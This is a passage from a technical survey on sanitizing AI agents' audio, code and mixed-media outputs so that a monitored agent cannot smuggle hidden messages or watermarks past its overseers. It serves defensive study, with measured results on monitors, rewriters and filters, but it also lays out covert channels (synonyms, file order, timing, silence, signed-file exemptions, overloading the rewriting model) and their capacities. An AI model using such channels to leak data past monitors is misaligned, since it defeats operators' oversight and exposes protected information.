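A vocoder also generates a new waveform, but from an acoustic description of the speech instead of the codec's codes, as *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) explains. The usual description is a mel spectrogram, which records how loud each band of frequencies is from moment to moment. It omits the exact alignment of the sound waves, so a mark that depends on that alignment disappears, while a mark in the loudness pattern can survive.

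*Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (Özer, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four vocoders on five watermarks. The vocoders raised the error rates of three watermarks to close to 50%. But Timbre's error rate was only 0.6% after HiFi-GAN, the vocoder Timbre relies on, and 19% after the vocoder that damaged it most. VoiceMark, which hides its message in the features that identify a speaker, had error rates of 1.7% to 5.5%.

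Combining a vocoder with ordinary audio distortion works better than either alone. The vocoder HiFi-GAN left about 88% of VoiceMark's capacity, a random mixture of noise, resampling and compression left 25%, and the two together left 8%.

Özer and colleagues then tried self voice conversion, which converts a speaker's voice into the same speaker's voice. The converter separates what the person is saying from who is speaking, sometimes tracks the pitch as well, and generates new speech from this information. One of their two converters, kNN-VC, replaces each short frame of sound with the average of the most similar frames in a reference recording of the speaker.

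| | Original | kNN-VC | RVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit error rate, five watermarks | 0% to 15% | 50% to 54% | 49% to 50% |
| Word error rate | 11.4% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| Speaker similarity (1 = identical) | 1.0 | 0.857 | 0.748 |
| Predicted quality (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.94 | 4.19 |

Both converters defeated all five marks, including the two that had survived vocoders. A speech recognizer transcribed the converted audio almost as accurately as the original, although the voice changed more than the words did. No single codec sanitized the audio this well, but the test didn't include senders who had trained against voice conversion. Conversion also leaves obvious places to hide a message. A converter that works frame by frame keeps the length of every pause, and one that tracks pitch keeps the sentence's intonation. If a speaker could make each of 20 pauses either short or long without sounding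 odd, the pauses alone could carry 20 bits.

Speech enhancement, which normally cleans up noisy recordings, can also remove marks, since a faint mark is a kind of noise added to clean speech. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports that enhancers that regenerate the speech with a language model remove marks best. Simpler enhancers are less reliable. When Chernin and Fetaya added noise as loud as the speech and then removed it with a standard denoiser, AudioSeal's detection score fell to 0.034, but CRAW's was still 0.944.

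### Transcribing speech and speaking it again

The most severe treatment transcribes the recording with speech recognition, deletes it, and generates new speech from the transcript. This is the closest audio equivalent of paraphrasing, although it keeps the words and changes only the sound. The sanitizer's synthesizer determines the pauses, pitch, emphasis and background noise, so the sender's choices of these are lost.

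If the synthesizer receives only the transcript, the payload can't exceed the information in the transcript. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 15 characters a second, and a good text compressor can store each character in roughly two bits. The limit is therefore about 30 bits per second, compared with 980 for SNAC. This limit holds for every way of hiding a message in the sound, unlike the results for codecs and vocoders.

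The remaining bits are in the wording, which a text sanitizer can deal with. It can drop filler words such as "um", standardize the spelling, and paraphrase the transcript before the synthesizer turns it into speech. If an AI system produced the original speech from text, the sanitizer can start from that text and skip the recognition step.

A standard synthesizer voice carries over nothing from the original recording, but it also removes the speaker's identity. A synthesizer can instead imitate the speaker from a short sample, but if that sample comes from the suspect recording, the sender can again use it to pass hidden messages. The VoiceMark watermark is designed to survive this kind of voice cloning. It is safer to use an older recording of the speaker that the sender had no control over, or a voice from a small approved list. A sender who can influence which of eight voices is used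 can still send three bits.

Re-speaking also loses cues that listeners may need, such as sarcasm, hesitation, and signs of distress in an emergency call. Recognition errors can also change the meaning, such as by turning "fifteen" into "fifty". Even on the original recordings, the transcripts from the recognizer that Özer and colleagues used differed from the reference text in about one word in nine. Some of those differences are probably only in spelling and punctuation, but a builder should still check names and numbers separately.

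### Music and other sounds

A transcript of a song keeps only the lyrics. A sanitizer could also write out the notes for software instruments to play, which would keep the melody but replace the singer and the performance. Most listeners would consider that a different piece of music, so sanitizing music is limited to compression, codecs or diffusion. In Xu and colleagues' tests, codecs left fewer usable bits in music than in speech, but still about 3 to 6 per clip by the same optimistic measure.

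Robinette and colleagues tested their diffusion sanitizer, DM-SUDS, on 250 recordings of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, each less than four seconds long. They used a public diffusion model trained to generate music. The hidden messages were sentences from Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*. Before sanitizing, the receiver read every message without error. After sanitizing, the bit error rate was 49.0% for low-order bits, 43.7% for spread spectrum (which spreads each bit over many samples), and 48.5% for a method that hides bits in wavelets (short wave patterns of different lengths).

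A message counted as destroyed if the error rate was above 20%. All three methods meet that standard easily, but it is far too lenient. At an error rate of 20%, each embedded bit still carries 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits of information, where h is the binary entropy function. A recording with 16,000 low-order bits per second could therefore still deliver about 4,400 usable bits per second, enough for 34 encryption keys of 128 bits each.

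The measured rates are much better than the threshold, but they don't show how much of the hidden messages survived. An error rate of 43.7% would leave about 0.012 bits per embedded bit, so a sender would need to embed at least 85 bits to deliver one. But the test messages were English text, not random bits. Every ordinary letter begins with a 0 in the standard encoding, so the spread-spectrum result may only mean that the decoder returned too many 0s.

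The effect on the sound is also uncertain. Robinette and colleagues measured it by the average squared error, which was 0.0013 for two of the methods. If the samples run from −1 to 1, the typical error is about 3.6% of the maximum level, which a listener could easily hear in a quiet recording.

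## Sanitizing code

A sanitizer can usually standardize a program's spacing, comments and local names without changing what the program does, though this makes the code somewhat harder for people to understand. Further changes remove more of the choices that could hide a message, but it is harder to check that they preserve the program's behavior.

Added noise and lossy compression have no direct equivalent for code, because both depend on small changes having small effects. A program that reads item 143 of a list instead of item 142 gets the wrong data. Random renaming and comment removal are the closest equivalents, but they work only on parts of the code that don't affect the result. In the parts that do affect it, a sanitizer can at most round numerical settings that only need to be approximately right.

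Suppose a user asks for a function that smooths out noisy sensor readings, and a model writes these ten lines:

```python
def smooth(readings):
    # Even out sudden jumps
    result = []
    level = readings[0]
    for value in readings:
        change = value - level
        step = 0.37 * change
        level = level + step
        result.append(level)
    return result
```

The function keeps a running level and moves it 37% of the way toward each new reading. A sender could have written it in many other ways. For a rough count, assume that these options are equally good and independent:

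- Layout: two or four spaces of indentation, and spaces around the `*` or none (2 bits).
- Comment: 16 suitable wordings (4 bits).
- Names: four suitable names for each of the five local variables (10 bits).
- Order: the two assignments before the loop can trade places, and so can `0.37` and `change` (2 bits).
- Statement: `level = level + step` or `level += step` (1 bit).
- Loop: `for`, or `while` with a counter (1 bit).
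- Constant: any value from 0.28 to 0.43 in steps of 0.01 (4 bits).
- Method: this one, or one of three others such as a moving average (2 bits).

The total is 26 bits. The table shows the layers of sanitizing applied in order. A syntax tree is the nested structure of statements and expressions that a computer builds when it reads a program. It omits spacing and comments.

| Layer | Choices it removes | How to check the program | Readability | Bits left |
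|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Layout | Syntax trees must match | Same or better | 24 |
| Comment removal | Comment wording | Syntax trees must match | Loses explanations | 20 |
| Systematic renaming | Local names | Trees must match apart from those names | Poor with names like `v1` | 10 |
| Canonical ordering | Order of independent parts | Dependency analysis and tests | Little change | 8 |
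| Syntax-tree rewriting | Interchangeable statements | Proof of each rule, and tests | Little change | 7 |
| Rule-based refactoring | Some loops and branches | Tests | Often better | 6 |
| Obfuscation | Nothing more here | Tests | Destroyed | 6 |
| Rewriting by a model | Perhaps the constant and method | Tests and review | Usually good | 0 to 6 |
| Reimplementation | The constant and method | Tests against the specification | Usually good | 0 |

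### What each layer can break

Formatters are the safest layer of sanitizing, but some keep the blank lines inside a function, and a sender can use those lines to hide a message. Regenerating the code from its syntax tree removes both the blank lines and the comments.

A comment is ordinary text, so a long one can hide a long message. Deleting the comment removes the message, but a few comments are instructions to other tools, such as `# type: ignore`, which makes a type checker skip a line. Deleting Python's docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions, can also change a program's output, because the program may print them as it runs. If readers need explanations, another model can write new comments after the sanitizer deletes the old ones.

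The same method works for names. A rule first renames every local variable to `v1`, `v2` and so on, and a model then suggests descriptive names based on the remaining code. The new names can't reveal the sender's choices, because the model never saw the original names. Renaming function parameters is riskier. Mohamed, Fathy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* that other parts of a project may pass a parameter by name, as in `smooth(readings=data)`, so renaming it breaks those calls. Renaming can also break code that looks up its own variables by name while running.

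Reordering code is harmless only if the parts are independent. Importing a Python module runs the code in it, so sorting the imports can change the order in which that code runs. Adding decimals in a different order can change the last digit. For example, a computer gets 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

Refactoring tools are designed to make code simpler or cleaner, not to give all equivalent versions the same form. A tool may tidy a clumsy loop but leave either of two equally good versions unchanged, so the choice between them still carries a bit. The table therefore assumes a rule that always turns a `while` loop of this kind into a `for` loop.

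Obfuscators rewrite code to make it hard for people to understand. They may add code that never runs, or break a function into numbered blocks and run them from one large loop. Obfuscation can suit programs that nobody will read or maintain, but it is a poor way to sanitize code that an assistant writes for programmers.

A model can also rewrite the whole function, though it may keep the 0.37. In a reimplementation, the sanitizer's model isn't given the original program and writes a new one from the specification. Nothing from the sender gets through if the user wrote the specification, but one written by the sender needs sanitizing as text. However, the sanitizer's model has to solve the problem itself, and Roger and Greenblatt doubted that a weaker model would understand code well enough even to paraphrase it.

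### The proof that obfuscation removes N-gram marks

As early as 2010, an evaluation of 14 watermarks for compiled Java programs, cited by Mohamed and colleagues, found them broadly vulnerable to changes that preserve behavior. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SrcMarker, which was designed to be more robust and hides bits in both variable names and syntax. Its ten kinds of syntax change allow at most 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits, per function. Most functions allow fewer because they lack some of the structures to be changed, such as loops.

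Mohamed and colleagues quote figures for Java showing that SrcMarker's decoder read 97.3% of the bits correctly before an attack and 62.7% after someone renamed every variable. If errors are independent, this reduces the usable capacity of a four-bit mark from about 3.3 bits per function to 0.19. A sender would then need roughly 700 functions to leak a 128-bit key, which is many for a script but not for a large project. They also cite a 2024 paper, *Is the watermarking of LLM-generated code robust?*, as showing that marks added during generation lose most of their detection power when someone inserts dead code or wraps the program in extra code.

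Most of those generation-time marks use N-grams, which are short runs of tokens. In a typical 5-gram scheme, the generator combines the last four tokens with a secret key, uses the result to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists, and favors green tokens. The detector repeats the calculation and counts the green tokens. Renaming a variable therefore disrupts the count at the variable and at the next four tokens.

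Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, proved that enough obfuscation defeats all such marks, given one assumption. They model the obfuscator as a random walk among equivalent programs:

1. Each step makes one random harmless change, such as renaming a variable or adding a comment, or does nothing. A later step can undo any change.
2. After enough steps, the chance of ending at a particular program no longer depends on where the walk began. It depends only on which set of programs the walk can reach.
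3. The assumption, which they call distribution consistency, is that the detector's results follow the same distribution within each reachable set as across all correct programs.
4. The detector then flags an obfuscated marked program no more often than an unmarked one. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it misses 99% of the marked programs.

The second step is more useful than the conclusion to someone building a sanitizer, because it applies however the sender hid the message. A long enough random walk erases whatever the sender encoded by choosing among programs that the obfuscator can turn into one another, but information encoded in the choice between separate sets of such programs survives. No ordinary obfuscation rule changes 0.37 to 0.38 or replaces the smoothing function's method with a moving average, so the function would keep its 6 bits however long the walk.

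The random walk may need many steps. Under simplifying conditions, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of steps grows with the cube of the program's length. Their own obfuscator takes 100 steps, so the support for such short walks is experimental.

To test the assumption, they took 1,620 strongly marked Python programs and ran 30 random walks from each. In 96.1% of cases, a statistical test found no difference between the detector's scores and those expected from unmarked code. That is about the share expected if the assumption always held, although a test with 30 samples per program could easily miss a small difference.

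Zhang and colleagues also ran four off-the-shelf obfuscators on three N-gram watermarks in Python and JavaScript. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a marked program higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of 1,280 AUROC results after obfuscation, all but nine were between 0.4 and 0.6. Even with PyMinifier, which only shortens code, 97.5% of results were in that range. They then built an unrealistically strong mark by generating 500 versions of each program and keeping whichever correct version had the most marked 5-grams. Obfuscation lowered its AUROC from 0.975 to 0.509.

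On longer tasks from real software projects, obfuscation lowered the average from 0.612 to 0.491. It took 0.23 seconds per change on one processor core, far less computation than having a model rewrite the code. But Zhang and colleagues judged the programs only by whether they still worked and acknowledge that they didn't measure readability.

In another comparison with real unmarked code, the average AUROC after obfuscation was 0.518. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a sender who marks some programs and not others could send about 0.0007 bits per program, or one bit per 1,400 programs.

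Obfuscators don't remove messages hidden in parts of the code they leave unchanged. For example, the data library pandas has two functions, `isna` and `isnull`, that do the same thing, so each call can encode one bit through the choice between them. Obfuscators don't swap calls to outside libraries, so they preserve that choice. Zhang and colleagues sketch a watermark that works this way and expect it to survive all the obfuscators they tested.

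A sanitizer can keep a list of such aliases and always use the same one. Less obvious substitutions require knowledge of the library. For an ordinary NumPy array, `np.square(x)` and `x ** 2` both square each element, but for NumPy's older matrix type, `x ** 2` multiplies the matrix by itself.

### Renaming, refactoring and rewriting by models

*MATRIX* hides the same mark in variable names and in syntax, and counts it as present if either copy passes the check. After random renaming, its detector found 96% to 99% of marks, because renaming left the syntax intact. It found 92% to 98% after refactoring with the tool pyrefact and 97% to 100% after formatting with black. Rewriting the code with GPT-4o lowered detection to 54% on one set of programs and 51% on another.

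The three mild treatments had little effect because each ran alone and left at least one channel largely untouched. A sanitizer should run them together and add rules for the specific constructions that carry bits. *MATRIX* assumes that the attacker doesn't know its transformation rules, because anyone who did could rewrite all the affected constructions and remove the mark.

Even with a detection rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of about 1%, a sender who marks some programs and not others would still get about 0.3 bits through per program.

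A model asked to rename variables may also do it less thoroughly than a rule would. In *PromptMark*, Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026) marked code by instructing models to favor certain first letters in names and comments. Deleting comments lowered the mark's AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.946. They then had GPT-Codex-5.3 paraphrase the code and rename variables where necessary, and the AUROC fell to 0.714, still well above chance. Changing every local variable to `v1`, `v2` and so on would have removed the mark from those names, leaving it only in function names, parameters and other names that a simple rule can't safely change.

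How much a rewrite damages a watermark also depends on which model does the rewriting. The team that developed the RoCoMark watermark had five models rewrite programs that each carried a four-bit mark. Under the same prompts, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged the marks more than GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The prompt also made a large difference. The table shows the results of four increasingly aggressive prompts on an early version of RoCoMark, before its designers trained it against model rewriting. The usable bits come from Roger and Greenblatt's formula for whole messages.

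| Rewriting prompt | Bits correct | Whole message correct | Usable bits per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 79% | 57% | 1.3 |
| Second | 76% | 51% | 1.1 |
| Third | 73% | 44% | 0.8 |
| Strongest | 64% | 31% | 0.4 |

With the mildest prompt, the model mainly changed variables and individual expressions. The strongest prompt encouraged it to change names, loops, intermediate results and the order of decisions together. This removed about two thirds of the hidden information that the mildest prompt had left, but a sender could still leak a 128-bit key in a little over 300 short programs.

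In one worked example, Zhang and colleagues attribute RoCoMark's survival partly to a `while` loop that DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept when it rewrote the function. But the model also rewrote the two rival versions with `while` loops, though they had used `for` loops, so the receiver could learn nothing from the loop in this example. The decoder must have relied on something else or guessed correctly.

These tests count only rewrites that passed checks of syntax, interface and behavior. A real sanitizer also needs a way to handle rewrites that fail. If it delivers the original program, the whole payload gets through, and a sender could exploit this by writing code that is hard to rewrite. Withholding the program or sending it to a person for review is safer.

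### Messages in the arrangement of files

Mohamed and colleagues designed PlaceMark, which hides its payload in the locations of a Python project's modules (individual code files), whereas all the layers so far change text inside files. A caching helper, for example, could reasonably go in a utilities folder or next to the code that uses it. If a module could go in any of eight folders, its location can carry 3 bits. Nine of the ten projects they measured had a nominal capacity of 249 to 2,166 bits.

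Researchers hid 64 bits in each of three projects, Django, Salt and Pylint, and then tried to remove them. Reformatting, sorting imports and deleting every comment caused no errors in the recovered message. Neither did 216 trials in which they renamed local variables, inserted dead code, wrapped code in error handlers, added print statements, or did all four. The combined treatment rewrote Salt's files 2,786 times, counting each change to the same file separately. This result is unsurprising, because none of the treatments moved or renamed a file. But it means that a sanitizer could erase every free choice inside the files and still let a 64-bit message through.

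Renaming files did disrupt the message, because the receiver identifies each module by its file name and the names of the functions and classes it defines. Renaming a tenth of the relevant files raised the bit error rate to between 36% and 49%, and renaming a quarter brought it close to chance. But Mohamed and colleagues didn't update the references to the renamed files, and almost none of the renamed projects still loaded. A sanitizer would have to update those references.

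Even then, renaming only works against this particular receiver. The modules are still in the folders the sender chose, so a receiver that recognized them by their contents might still read the message. To erase the sender's choice of folders, the sanitizer has to move the modules.

Moving modules at random works poorly. When Mohamed and colleagues moved half of Django's modules, about 25% of the payload bits were wrong, which leaves roughly 12 usable bits out of 64, and only 27% of the altered copies still loaded. Concentrating the moves on modules that could carry data raised the error rate to 52%, but none of those copies loaded. Repairing the references didn't help. In the failures they inspected, the moves had created circular imports, in which two modules each need the other to load first.

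PlaceMark's own encoder avoids this problem by checking the imports after each round of moves and trying other folders if something breaks. A sanitizer could do the same with random bits as the payload, which would choose a random location for nearly every movable module. This seems feasible, since only 3 of 256 bits were wrong when the encoder used 80% of the available modules in Django. Mohamed and colleagues consider an attacker that checks imports this way the strongest they know of, but they didn't test one.

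They also leave open whether a project could have one canonical arrangement. Putting all modules in a single folder would be the simplest, and the one project they measured with no capacity had only one suitable folder. But large projects often have many files with the same name, and programmers use folders to find things. Moving modules also breaks any outside program that imports them from their old locations, which is a serious problem for a published library but matters little for a project that a model has just written.

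### When the tests pass and the program is wrong

Canonicalization removes a choice completely, but it is safe only if the forms it merges are equivalent. For example, a sanitizer might always replace `level = level + step` with `level += step`, which does the same thing for ordinary numbers.

Suppose each reading is a row of decimal numbers from several sensors, stored as a NumPy array. The line `level = readings[0]` makes `level` another name for the first row. The longer statement creates a new row, while the shorter one changes the existing row, so the sanitized function would overwrite the user's data and return a list in which every entry is the same row. Tests that use single numbers would all pass. Replacing the shorter statement with the longer one isn't safe either, because some programs rely on the shorter one to change existing data.

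Widely used tools make such mistakes too. In the *Disappearing Ink* tests, PyMinifier broke 0.21% of programs that had worked before. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues inspected, it had turned a list-like object with one item, such as `(x,)`, into the item itself. The tests detected no breakage from the other three obfuscators.

Passing tests is limited evidence because tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. *MATRIX* acknowledges that unit tests can't guarantee equivalence in every edge case. After embedding a PlaceMark payload in Django, Mohamed and colleagues ran the project's suite of 16,412 tests, of which 1,626 were skipped. The only new failure was in a test that expected a module's old location to appear in some text. An outside program that depended on that text could fail in the same way, and Django's tests wouldn't reveal it.

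Unlike an ordinary tester, a sanitizer can use the original program as a reference. It can run both versions on thousands of generated inputs and compare the results without knowing the right answers. This still takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues note that EvalPlus, a benchmark for AI-written code, used a model to write about 30 starting inputs for each task and then generated 1,000 more, with a time limit of an hour. The comparison should include errors, running time and changes to the input data, since the NumPy mistake involves the last of these.

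Requiring strict equivalence also protects some hidden messages. The smoothing function stops with an error if the list of readings is empty, but the sender could have made it return an empty list instead. If the user never supplies an empty list, the sender can use this choice to hide one more bit. A sanitizer that preserves behavior exactly must preserve that bit. To remove it, the sanitizer needs a specification that either defines the behavior for an empty list or lets the sanitizer choose it.

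A builder therefore has to decide how much risk each layer is worth. In the example, formatting, comment removal and local renaming reduce the function's capacity from 26 bits to 10, and comparing syntax trees catches nearly every error these steps could introduce. A sender would then need 13 such functions to leak a 128-bit key. Reordering, statement rewriting and refactoring raise that number only to 22, and each can break the program in ways its tests may miss. For software that handles payments or controls machinery, the gain probably doesn't justify that risk. If requiring 13 functions doesn't give enough protection, reimplementing the code from the user's own specification removes much more hidden data, but it requires a capable model and tests thorough enough to verify the new code.

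## Running one sanitizer over mixed outputs

An AI agent's reply may contain a written answer, a chart, a voice clip and a script, and each part needs different treatment. Every treatment has a drawback, such as delay, lost detail or the risk of breaking a program. To limit these drawbacks, an operator may want to sanitize only the outputs that look suspicious, but a sender can then hide messages in whichever type of output looks least suspicious.

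### Sanitizing everything or only what a detector flags

Dimgba and Williams tested both policies on the same answers in November 2026, using a system they call StegoGuard-LM. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, wrote the answers. The researchers hid messages in three ways: in the choice among likely tokens (one bit per token), in synonyms (one to four bits per answer) and in invisible characters (eight bits per answer). All three methods worked on 104 answers, which gave 312 texts with messages and 104 clean ones.

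A detector scored each text on 17 measurements, 15 of which were based on the probabilities two other language models assigned to the wording. A two-billion-parameter model rewrote the texts that the detector flagged. A separate scanner deleted any invisible characters, whatever the text's score. The table compares rewriting every text with rewriting only those flagged at each of two detector settings. The sensitive setting is meant to give the best balance between missed messages and false alarms, and the cautious one is meant to flag only 1% of clean answers.

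| | Always on | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

With the cautious detector, the system stopped half of all messages and altered only one clean answer. But a sender who can choose the channel can use only synonyms and get 103 of 104 messages through. Sending a 256-bit encryption key this way takes between 65 and 259 answers, depending on how many bits each answer holds. With the rewriter always on, sending the same key takes at least 6,600 answers, counting only messages that arrive whole.

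A better rewriter would not fix this, because most synonym messages never reach it. Swapping one common word for another barely changes how probable a text looks. The detector scored a text with a token-choice message above a clean one 99% of the time, but a text with a synonym message only 73% of the time. Its overall F1 score of 0.893 obscures this difference. Flagging every text would have scored 0.857, because three quarters of the test texts carried messages.

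The sensitive setting left two thirds of the clean answers unchanged but let through 32 messages hidden in synonyms instead of one. In real use, nearly all outputs are clean. If one output in 1,000 carried a message, the system would alter more than 300 clean answers for every message it stopped. The detector was trained on examples of all three hiding methods, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar one.

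Dimgba and Williams also let senders react to failure over four rounds, using 48 of the answers and a sensitive detector. After each round, a sender learned whether the detector had flagged the answer, how the system had treated it, and whether the message had arrived whole. Senders that could change methods did so only when the message had not arrived whole. The table gives the total bits that all 48 answers delivered in a round when the rewriter worked the same way every time.

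| Sender's response to failure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same method | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Try another method in the same channel | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Switch between token choices and synonyms | 10 bits | 19 bits |

The evidence from this test that switching helps is statistically weak. The advantage came from only six of the 48 answers and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.13, against a threshold of 0.05). Most of these answers were also in the detector's training data. But the switching rule was crude, and a more sensible one could have done better. Eighteen senders moved to token choices after their synonym messages failed, although token choices never got a message through. The detector's uneven record is stronger evidence that switching helps than this test is.

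Making the rewriter less predictable didn't help either. When it varied its wording at random, synonym messages survived in 10 of 312 attempts, compared with 1 of 104 when it didn't. Random variation has done better on network traffic. Mazurczyk and colleagues built a sanitizer that keeps changing which of its rules are active, so that a sender can't find a gap and rely on it. Hidden transmissions took longer to finish than with a fixed set of rules, and processor load was about the same. But changing the active rules makes sense mainly when the sanitizer doesn't have the computing power to run them all at once. An AI system can usually apply every rule that needs little computation to every output, so a sender can't wait for one of those rules to be switched off.

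A practical policy is to run the exact rules, such as character cleanup, file rebuilding and code formatting, on every output. The operator can decide whether to use expensive or damaging treatments, such as paraphrasing and resynthesis, based on what the model has seen and who will receive the output. For example, if an agent has read a password file, the sanitizer can rewrite everything the agent later sends outside the company, so a sender can't avoid the treatment by careful wording.

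### One monitor for text, images and audio

Metere published a design in May 2026 for a monitor that handles text, images and audio together and measures what gets through in the same way for each. Text goes through ten stages, which fall into five groups:

1. A canonicalizer removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and standardizes spacing and the order of JSON keys.
2. A tracker blocks passwords and other values that the operator has marked as sensitive.
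3. Two scanners estimate how much random-looking data a message contains and flag near-copies of earlier messages.
4. Three rewriting stages deal with repeated spaces and punctuation, with synonyms and grammar, and with wording in general. The last of these uses a language model, and an operator runs either it or the synonym rules, but not both.
5. The remaining stages delay messages, limit how many the agent can send, and optionally add filler traffic.

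Each stage can pass a message on, change it, delay it or cancel it. If an active stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message, but if the language model that rewrites text is unavailable, the text goes out without a rewrite. A sender who could overload that model could get text past this stage unchanged, so it would be safer to hold the message until the model is back. The rule against using both a full rewrite and fixed wording rules is also questionable. Metere argues that the rewrite makes the fixed rules unnecessary, but in Anwar and colleagues' loan test, paraphrasers kept formatting that a simple rule would have standardized.

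By default, most of the monitor's stages only keep a log, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. In Metere's results, this default mode closed five of the nine text channels, including invisible characters and key order. The monitor logged the other four, which used extra spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data, but they kept their full capacity and the receiver still got the hidden messages. Their capacity fell to zero only after the operator turned on the remaining stages.

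Images go through a separate filter that reduces the number of levels in each color. The table gives the full range of settings for a 128-by-128-pixel test image. The two middle columns show how often a receiver read the hidden bit correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Levels per color | Lowest bit | Second-lowest bit | Largest change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
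| 255 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1 | Under 0.01 |
| 200 | 76.7% | 88.9% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 | 0.51 |
| 64 (default) | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 | 4.20 |

Each time the number of levels is halved, one more bit becomes unusable for hiding data, and the change to the picture roughly doubles. Metere also tried converting the picture to the four printing ink colors (CMYK), rounding the values there, and converting it back. To match the effect of rounding directly to 64 levels, this method had to change some values by 3 instead of 2, partly because it left pure black pixels unchanged.

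The table stops at the second-lowest bit, but the third-lowest is still readable at 64 levels. A color picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has enough of those bits to hold 12,288 keys of 256 bits each. The filter should also have little effect on marks that survive JPEG at quality 50, since it changes the picture much less than that compression does.

The audio filter deletes everything outside the range of human hearing (20 to 20,000 hertz) and every component far weaker than the loudest one. In Metere's tests, it reduced the receiver's accuracy from 100% to 52.7% for hidden ultrasonic tones, and from 99.4% to 51.1% for hidden audible-range tones with a thousandth of the loudest component's amplitude.

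These are easy targets because each lies in a part of the sound that the filter removes completely. In Chernin and Fetaya's tests, the AudioSeal watermark was still detectable after they removed everything above 2,000 hertz. Metere's illustration of the filter uses an artificial three-note chord lasting 170 milliseconds. Real music has quiet instruments and fading echoes, some of which might fall below the cutoff along with the hidden tones.

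A picture's overall brightness was the one channel that Metere could limit but not close. Rounding brightness to eight levels still allows up to 3 bits per picture. A sender who used only light and dark could send one bit per picture without errors, whether the filter rounded to eight levels or two. The filter doesn't round contrast or color tint, which might carry a few more bits in the same way.

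Metere's main claim is that residual capacity is zero on every channel that a sanitizer can destroy. This result covers 14 of 15 fixed encoders, all but the brightness encoder. It doesn't apply to a sender who reads the design and writes a new encoder. Metere also left paraphrasing by a language model out of the measurements, although it is the only stage that could deal with wording outside a fixed list. The system comes from Metere's company, Enclawed, so a test by outsiders with new encoders would be much more informative.

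The common measure also gives only the information that survives per hidden bit. To compare text with images, an operator still has to multiply that figure by the number of hiding places in each.

The sanitizer also has to separate a mixed output into its parts correctly. A paraphraser would damage a script inside a written answer, and a pixel filter wouldn't change the wording of a caption inside an image. The sanitizer should identify each part by decoding it rather than by trusting its file name or label, which the sender chooses, and should hold back any part it can't decode. Metere notes that the text stages process only the text of a message. Interactive elements such as buttons, and the delivery information around the message, need their own checkpoint.

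### Messages between the items

Even if the sanitizer cleans every item perfectly, the sender can still hide a message in the items' order, number, size and timing. If an agent attaches six files whose order doesn't matter, the 720 possible orders can carry 9.5 bits. To remove that message, the sanitizer has to shuffle all six files together. If three are images and three are audio clips, and it shuffles each type separately, there are still 20 possible patterns of images and clips, which can carry 4.3 bits.

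The number of items can also carry a message. An agent that may send one to eight pictures can hide 3 bits in how many it sends. The sanitizer can remove these bits by taking the number from the user's request instead of from the agent.

A file's size can carry a hidden message even when the file is encrypted, because an onlooker can still see its size. A file of up to one megabyte can have about a million sizes, enough to encode about 20 bits. If the sanitizer pads each file to the next multiple of 64 kilobytes, only 16 sizes remain, enough for 4 bits, and the average file grows by about 32 kilobytes. Padding has to come last because the other sanitizing steps change the file's size. It also doesn't hide the length of the text from a receiver who can open the file and count the sentences. Metere lists message size among the channels to defend but gives no separate result for it.

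Metere compared several defenses against information hidden in the timing of messages. A random delay before each message blurs the pattern without removing it. Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed interval reduced the measured information to zero, but only because the sender in the test always had another message ready.

A sender can hide a message in its choice of when to stay silent. If the monitor releases at most one message every ten seconds, the sender can encode a 1 by sending something in a ten-second slot and a 0 by sending nothing, which delivers 256 bits in 43 minutes. To close this channel, the monitor has to fill the silent slots with dummy messages that the receiver can't tell from real ones. This is feasible between two programs but hardly feasible between an assistant and a person, and Metere's monitor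 does this only if the operator asks for it.

### Media that skip the sanitizer

Some media lose their value when sanitized, and no classifier can reliably tell music from data encoded as audible tones. Metere therefore exempts files digitally signed by a trusted program. When the system starts, the operator fixes a list of trusted signing keys and permitted kinds of media, such as charts or synthetic speech. A signed file passes unchanged if its content matches the signature and its kind is on the list. The monitor filters everything else.

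A signature shows which program made a file, but a trusted program may have followed the sender's instructions. If an agent asks a trusted chart program for a chart, the agent still chooses the numbers, labels and possibly the colors. The program signs the chart, and the monitor passes it unchanged, including any message hidden in those choices. The monitor also preserves the order of signed files, so the order of five signed charts can carry another 6.9 bits. An attacker who takes over the trusted program can make it sign anything until it restarts, a risk that Metere accepts.

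The exemption works best for files that the agent only forwards. For example, a hospital scanner could sign its scans, and a valid signature would show that the agent hadn't altered the scan. The agent could still choose which scan to send, but it couldn't hide anything inside one. When the trusted program makes media at the agent's request, the sanitizer should clean the program's inputs first.

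### From leftover bits to a leak budget

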